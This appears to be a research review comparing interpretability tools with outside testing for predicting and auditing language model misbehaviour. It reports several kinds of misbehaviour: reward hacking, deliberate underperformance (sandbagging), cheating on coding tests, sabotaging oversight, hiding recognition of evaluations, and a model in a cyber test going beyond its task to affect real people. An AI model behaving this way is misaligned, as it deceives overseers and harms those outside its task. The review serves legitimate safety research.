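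Researchers discovered this in a model's answers and then looked inside the model for a cause. Nobody seems to have predicted it from a model's features or circuits.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find those whose activity rose most after training on bad data. They then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 to see which ones made it misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced misalignment.

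They suggest that GPT-4o had learned many personas from its original training text, including nasty ones. A nasty persona makes bad car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens that persona, which then affects answers on other subjects. This explanation is plausible, and the steering results support it.

The feature's activity also separated the misaligned models from the others perfectly, but the team had chosen the feature partly because it became more active in those same models, which makes this weaker evidence. A better test used models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

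In another case, a model trained to cheat at coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. A broader set of ordinary tests showed that the model was also more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature's increased activity was therefore a sign of a problem that the main test missed, though the broader tests revealed it too.

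These are real early warnings, but they came after retraining, from a feature that researchers found only because they already knew about the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, since the behaviour was conspicuous and the training was short. When they searched without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activity rose most. Someone reading that list might have noticed it, but would have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

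### Persona directions before and during training

A forecast made before retraining would be more useful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed monitoring and controlling character traits such as sycophancy with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to those traits. They also proposed using the vectors to predict, from activity measured before training, how training would shift a trait.

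The directions exist early enough for this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from that stage can still steer the finished chatbot. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is a forecast from internals, but the pretrained model's alignment scores also showed signs of a correlation with those after fine-tuning, so the activity may partly reflect which questions tend to draw bad answers anyway.

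Other internal signals have been less helpful. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the size and direction of weight changes during training did not reliably indicate when misalignment began. Whether misalignment appeared at all depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Even a researcher who knows the right direction may not be able to predict what changing it will do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares three ways of interfering with the same persona direction, including results from another team:

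- Removing the direction from the model's activity reduced misalignment.
- Steering the model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.
- Preventing training from changing the weights along the direction made no difference.

The suggested explanation for the rise is that training overcompensated for the steering. This resembles self-repair, except that the compensation comes from the training process and permanently changes the weights.

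It is also unclear which models are at risk. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. But other researchers have found the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite one with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

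Differences in the data and the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways. A correct forecast of the rate might therefore be of little help in predicting what a model would do.

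### A forecast from behaviour alone

The most successful forecast of how far bad behaviour will spread uses no internal information. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a single line:

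z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the line gives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 for home repairs, or about 54% unsafe. If 50% of the medical answers are unsafe, it gives −0.5, or about 31%.

When the team fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Exceptions included one pair of subjects in which β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

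The method only works if other models have already been tested in both subjects, so it couldn't have revealed that insecure code leads to malicious answers before anyone had thought to look. It also saves little effort, because asking a retrained model about home repairs is about as easy as asking it about medicine. The line is more useful for choosing how to train. For example, it suggests that changing the learning rate or the length of training reduces the spread of unsafe behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of what it was supposed to learn.

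Changing which layers are retrained can work better. When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only three layers, unsafe behaviour spread less if they chose the last three than if they chose the first three. This was true for all ten pairs of subjects when they combined results across models, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Knowing which layers were retrained therefore helped to predict the result, but the team learned this by retraining models, not by working out what the layers do.

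Steering experiments would not have revealed it. In the one model where the team tried both steering and retraining, steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and the spread to other subjects did not shrink with depth as it had with retraining. As with causal tracing and editing, the effect of one intervention at a layer poorly predicted the effect of another at the same layer.

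## Audits of large models, compared with testing from outside

Developers also need to find problems that nobody has thought to look for. In an audit, investigators examine a finished model for undesirable behaviour or aims without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. To measure how much looking inside a model helps, researchers can plant a problem in it and give investigators different tools.

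### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind, which took place at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and reward models make systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing such mistakes, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the second stage hadn't covered, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

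Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

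The exercise shows that internal tools can help uncover a hidden aim, but not that they were necessary. The successful teams also had the training data, which described the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. A single failure of testing from outside is also weak evidence that it can't work.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

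With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools worked from outside, using another model to write many varied prompts for the target, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Internal tools did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

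Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average but helped in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 audits by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. However, two of the outside tools found it in 15 of 16.

Part of the problem was the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. When it audited a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

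*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, including some that did so, and another team tried to identify them. Neither the models' outputs nor their internals let the second team do this reliably. Further training was better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This may matter less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do than to an auditor looking for deception.

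### When a model explains itself

An internal tool can also seem useful when the investigator could have learned as much by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what a tool reveals from what the model reveals when asked. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule. One rule might be to break a policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

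A program then used ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
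| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient methods, which estimate how much the answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly, were the only internal tools that consistently helped. When Zhong and colleagues examined why, they found that gradients tended to show which pieces of information the rule used. The sparse autoencoder's features mostly described what was in the input, and were no better than chance at showing whether the model's decision depended on it.

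Even the gradient methods' advantage is smaller than it looks. Without any internal information, a simple program got 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% right by taking a vote among the rules of the expected type that fitted the ten decisions. The program had been given the type of rule, though, which is a big help that a real auditor wouldn't have. Internal information helped most when there were few examples. With only three decisions, the best gradient method added about ten points in the cases without a true explanation.

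### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find from inside, since narrow training tends to leave obvious traces. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activity even when nothing in the prompt mentions it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender. The model's activity contained strong signals for "female" while it was denying this.

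Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that had arisen on its own. In one case, they asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, which Gemma made only once in 30 attempts when they were changed to "a" and "b".

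They collected thousands of cases like this and turned them into a prediction test. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with other predictors and after an AI agent spent a night adjusting the tools.

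The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The most verbose tool, which describes activity in ordinary sentences, produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Predicting the behaviour requires knowing that connection, which a list of active features doesn't provide.

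Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change the model's activity, because these come close to running the experiment whose outcome is to be predicted. They also didn't test circuits, which are meant to capture causes. The result is therefore evidence against predicting behaviour by reading off features, but it is weaker evidence about the more laborious methods.

Interpretability researchers sometimes reply that their tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, the language model Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

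By contrast, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering, an internal method, revealed substantial bias in some models' decisions. Ordinary tests, which change the input and compare the answers, had found little. A different way of changing the input then confirmed the bias, so outside testing could detect it, but only with the right test.

### Simple probes at Google DeepMind

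Monitoring is easier than auditing because the developer already knows what to look for. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team hoped that a detector built from meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe.

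The ordinary probe performed best and was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. No single sparse autoencoder feature worked well as a detector. A combination of about twenty did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the sparse autoencoder on more chat data closed only about half of the gap. The sparse autoencoder probably did worse because it rebuilds a model's activity imperfectly and loses some information that a probe can use.

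A probe also reads the model's internal activity, so this result doesn't favour outside testing. But using a probe doesn't require knowing what the model's components do, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for studying representations.

The team went on to develop probes for practical use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed badly when prompts became much longer. They designed better ones, and Google now uses probes to help detect misuse of Gemini. The team also continued some work on sparse autoencoders, and later released a large new set of them for other researchers. Barez and colleagues distinguish the team's "pragmatic" kind of interpretability, which judges methods by their performance on safety-related tasks, from an "ambitious" kind that aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

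### Forecasting rare behaviour from outputs

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send it billions. A failure that never occurs in testing could still occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures without examining any components.

The analysis starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model responds to that query with the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both get safe answers in a test even if one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the behaviour and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating each query many times. For a specific output, they can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the output's tokens, which works even when the chance is tiny.

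Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will go as the number of queries grows. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln p(n)) = α + β ln n.

Plotting the left side against ln n gives a straight line. Statisticians have shown that the extremes of many kinds of data follow such lines. Jones and colleagues fit α and β to the ten riskiest test queries and then extend the line.

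The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p(n) by the same number. Suppose that p(100) is 10⁻⁸ and p(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
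| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the forecast indicates a risk of problems at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no bad choice had been likely in testing, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14.

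This is a stronger result than anyone has obtained from the components of a large model. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates of rare events, for example, have so far worked only on small random networks. But someone must first name the behaviour to be forecast, and the method assumes that test queries resemble those real users will send. It would not detect a model that behaves well until 2032 and badly afterwards. The largest forecasts went only about a thousand times beyond the test data, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

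### Models that recognise tests

Collecting more outputs doesn't help much if models recognise the tests, as they increasingly do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Reading what a model writes is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

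A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and it is hard to establish whether recognising the test has changed its behaviour. In an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or noticing the test explains the improvement. Counting good and bad runs can't settle this, since both explanations predict the same counts.

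Looking inside a model has the most to offer when the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in one style during tests and in another during normal use. By steering its internal activity, they could make it use its normal style even when the prompt contained signs of a test. They could check that the method worked because they had trained the difference into the model themselves.

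Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Anthropic has used internal tools to look for unspoken recognition in its own models, but, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, there is no known right answer to check the findings against. The tools have also failed to predict the effects of simple changes to a prompt, which is a reason to be cautious about their findings here.

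### METR's judgment of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has to combine all these kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment present across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones, experiments with deliberately bad training, and a direct assessment of the models' alignment. It also argues that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had been missed. One limitation it states is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

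Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent evaluation group. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

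The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked only for minor changes, none of which altered the conclusions. If METR is right, the case that models are safe will get weaker as they become more capable, unless the evidence about their alignment improves. At present, neither outside testing nor examining the models' internals comes close to providing that evidence.

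### Long tasks and teams of agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, so even a small error rate in predicting single steps makes the whole sequence hard to predict. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly is about 37%.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used real websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the page's available actions. In about a third of 2,071 steps, it produced an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type in a search box that wasn't among its options, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

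A probe could partly predict these invented actions before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of them and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Changing particular attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. A program could catch every invented action by checking it against the list, so the experiment matters mainly as a test of whether researchers can explain an agent's mistakes.

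They couldn't explain much, partly because of how agents work. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for choosing "Mary" by comparing sentences that differed only in the names. But two steps of an agent's task differ in the page, the available actions and everything the agent has done so far. The agent can also get the information it relies on from different places. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list, the agent could still recover the item from its own history in about half of the valid steps, because it had used the same item before.

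The behaviour of a group of agents also depends on how people have organised it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting a model into a team changes its inputs but not its weights, so a study of the model working alone could easily miss this effect. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.
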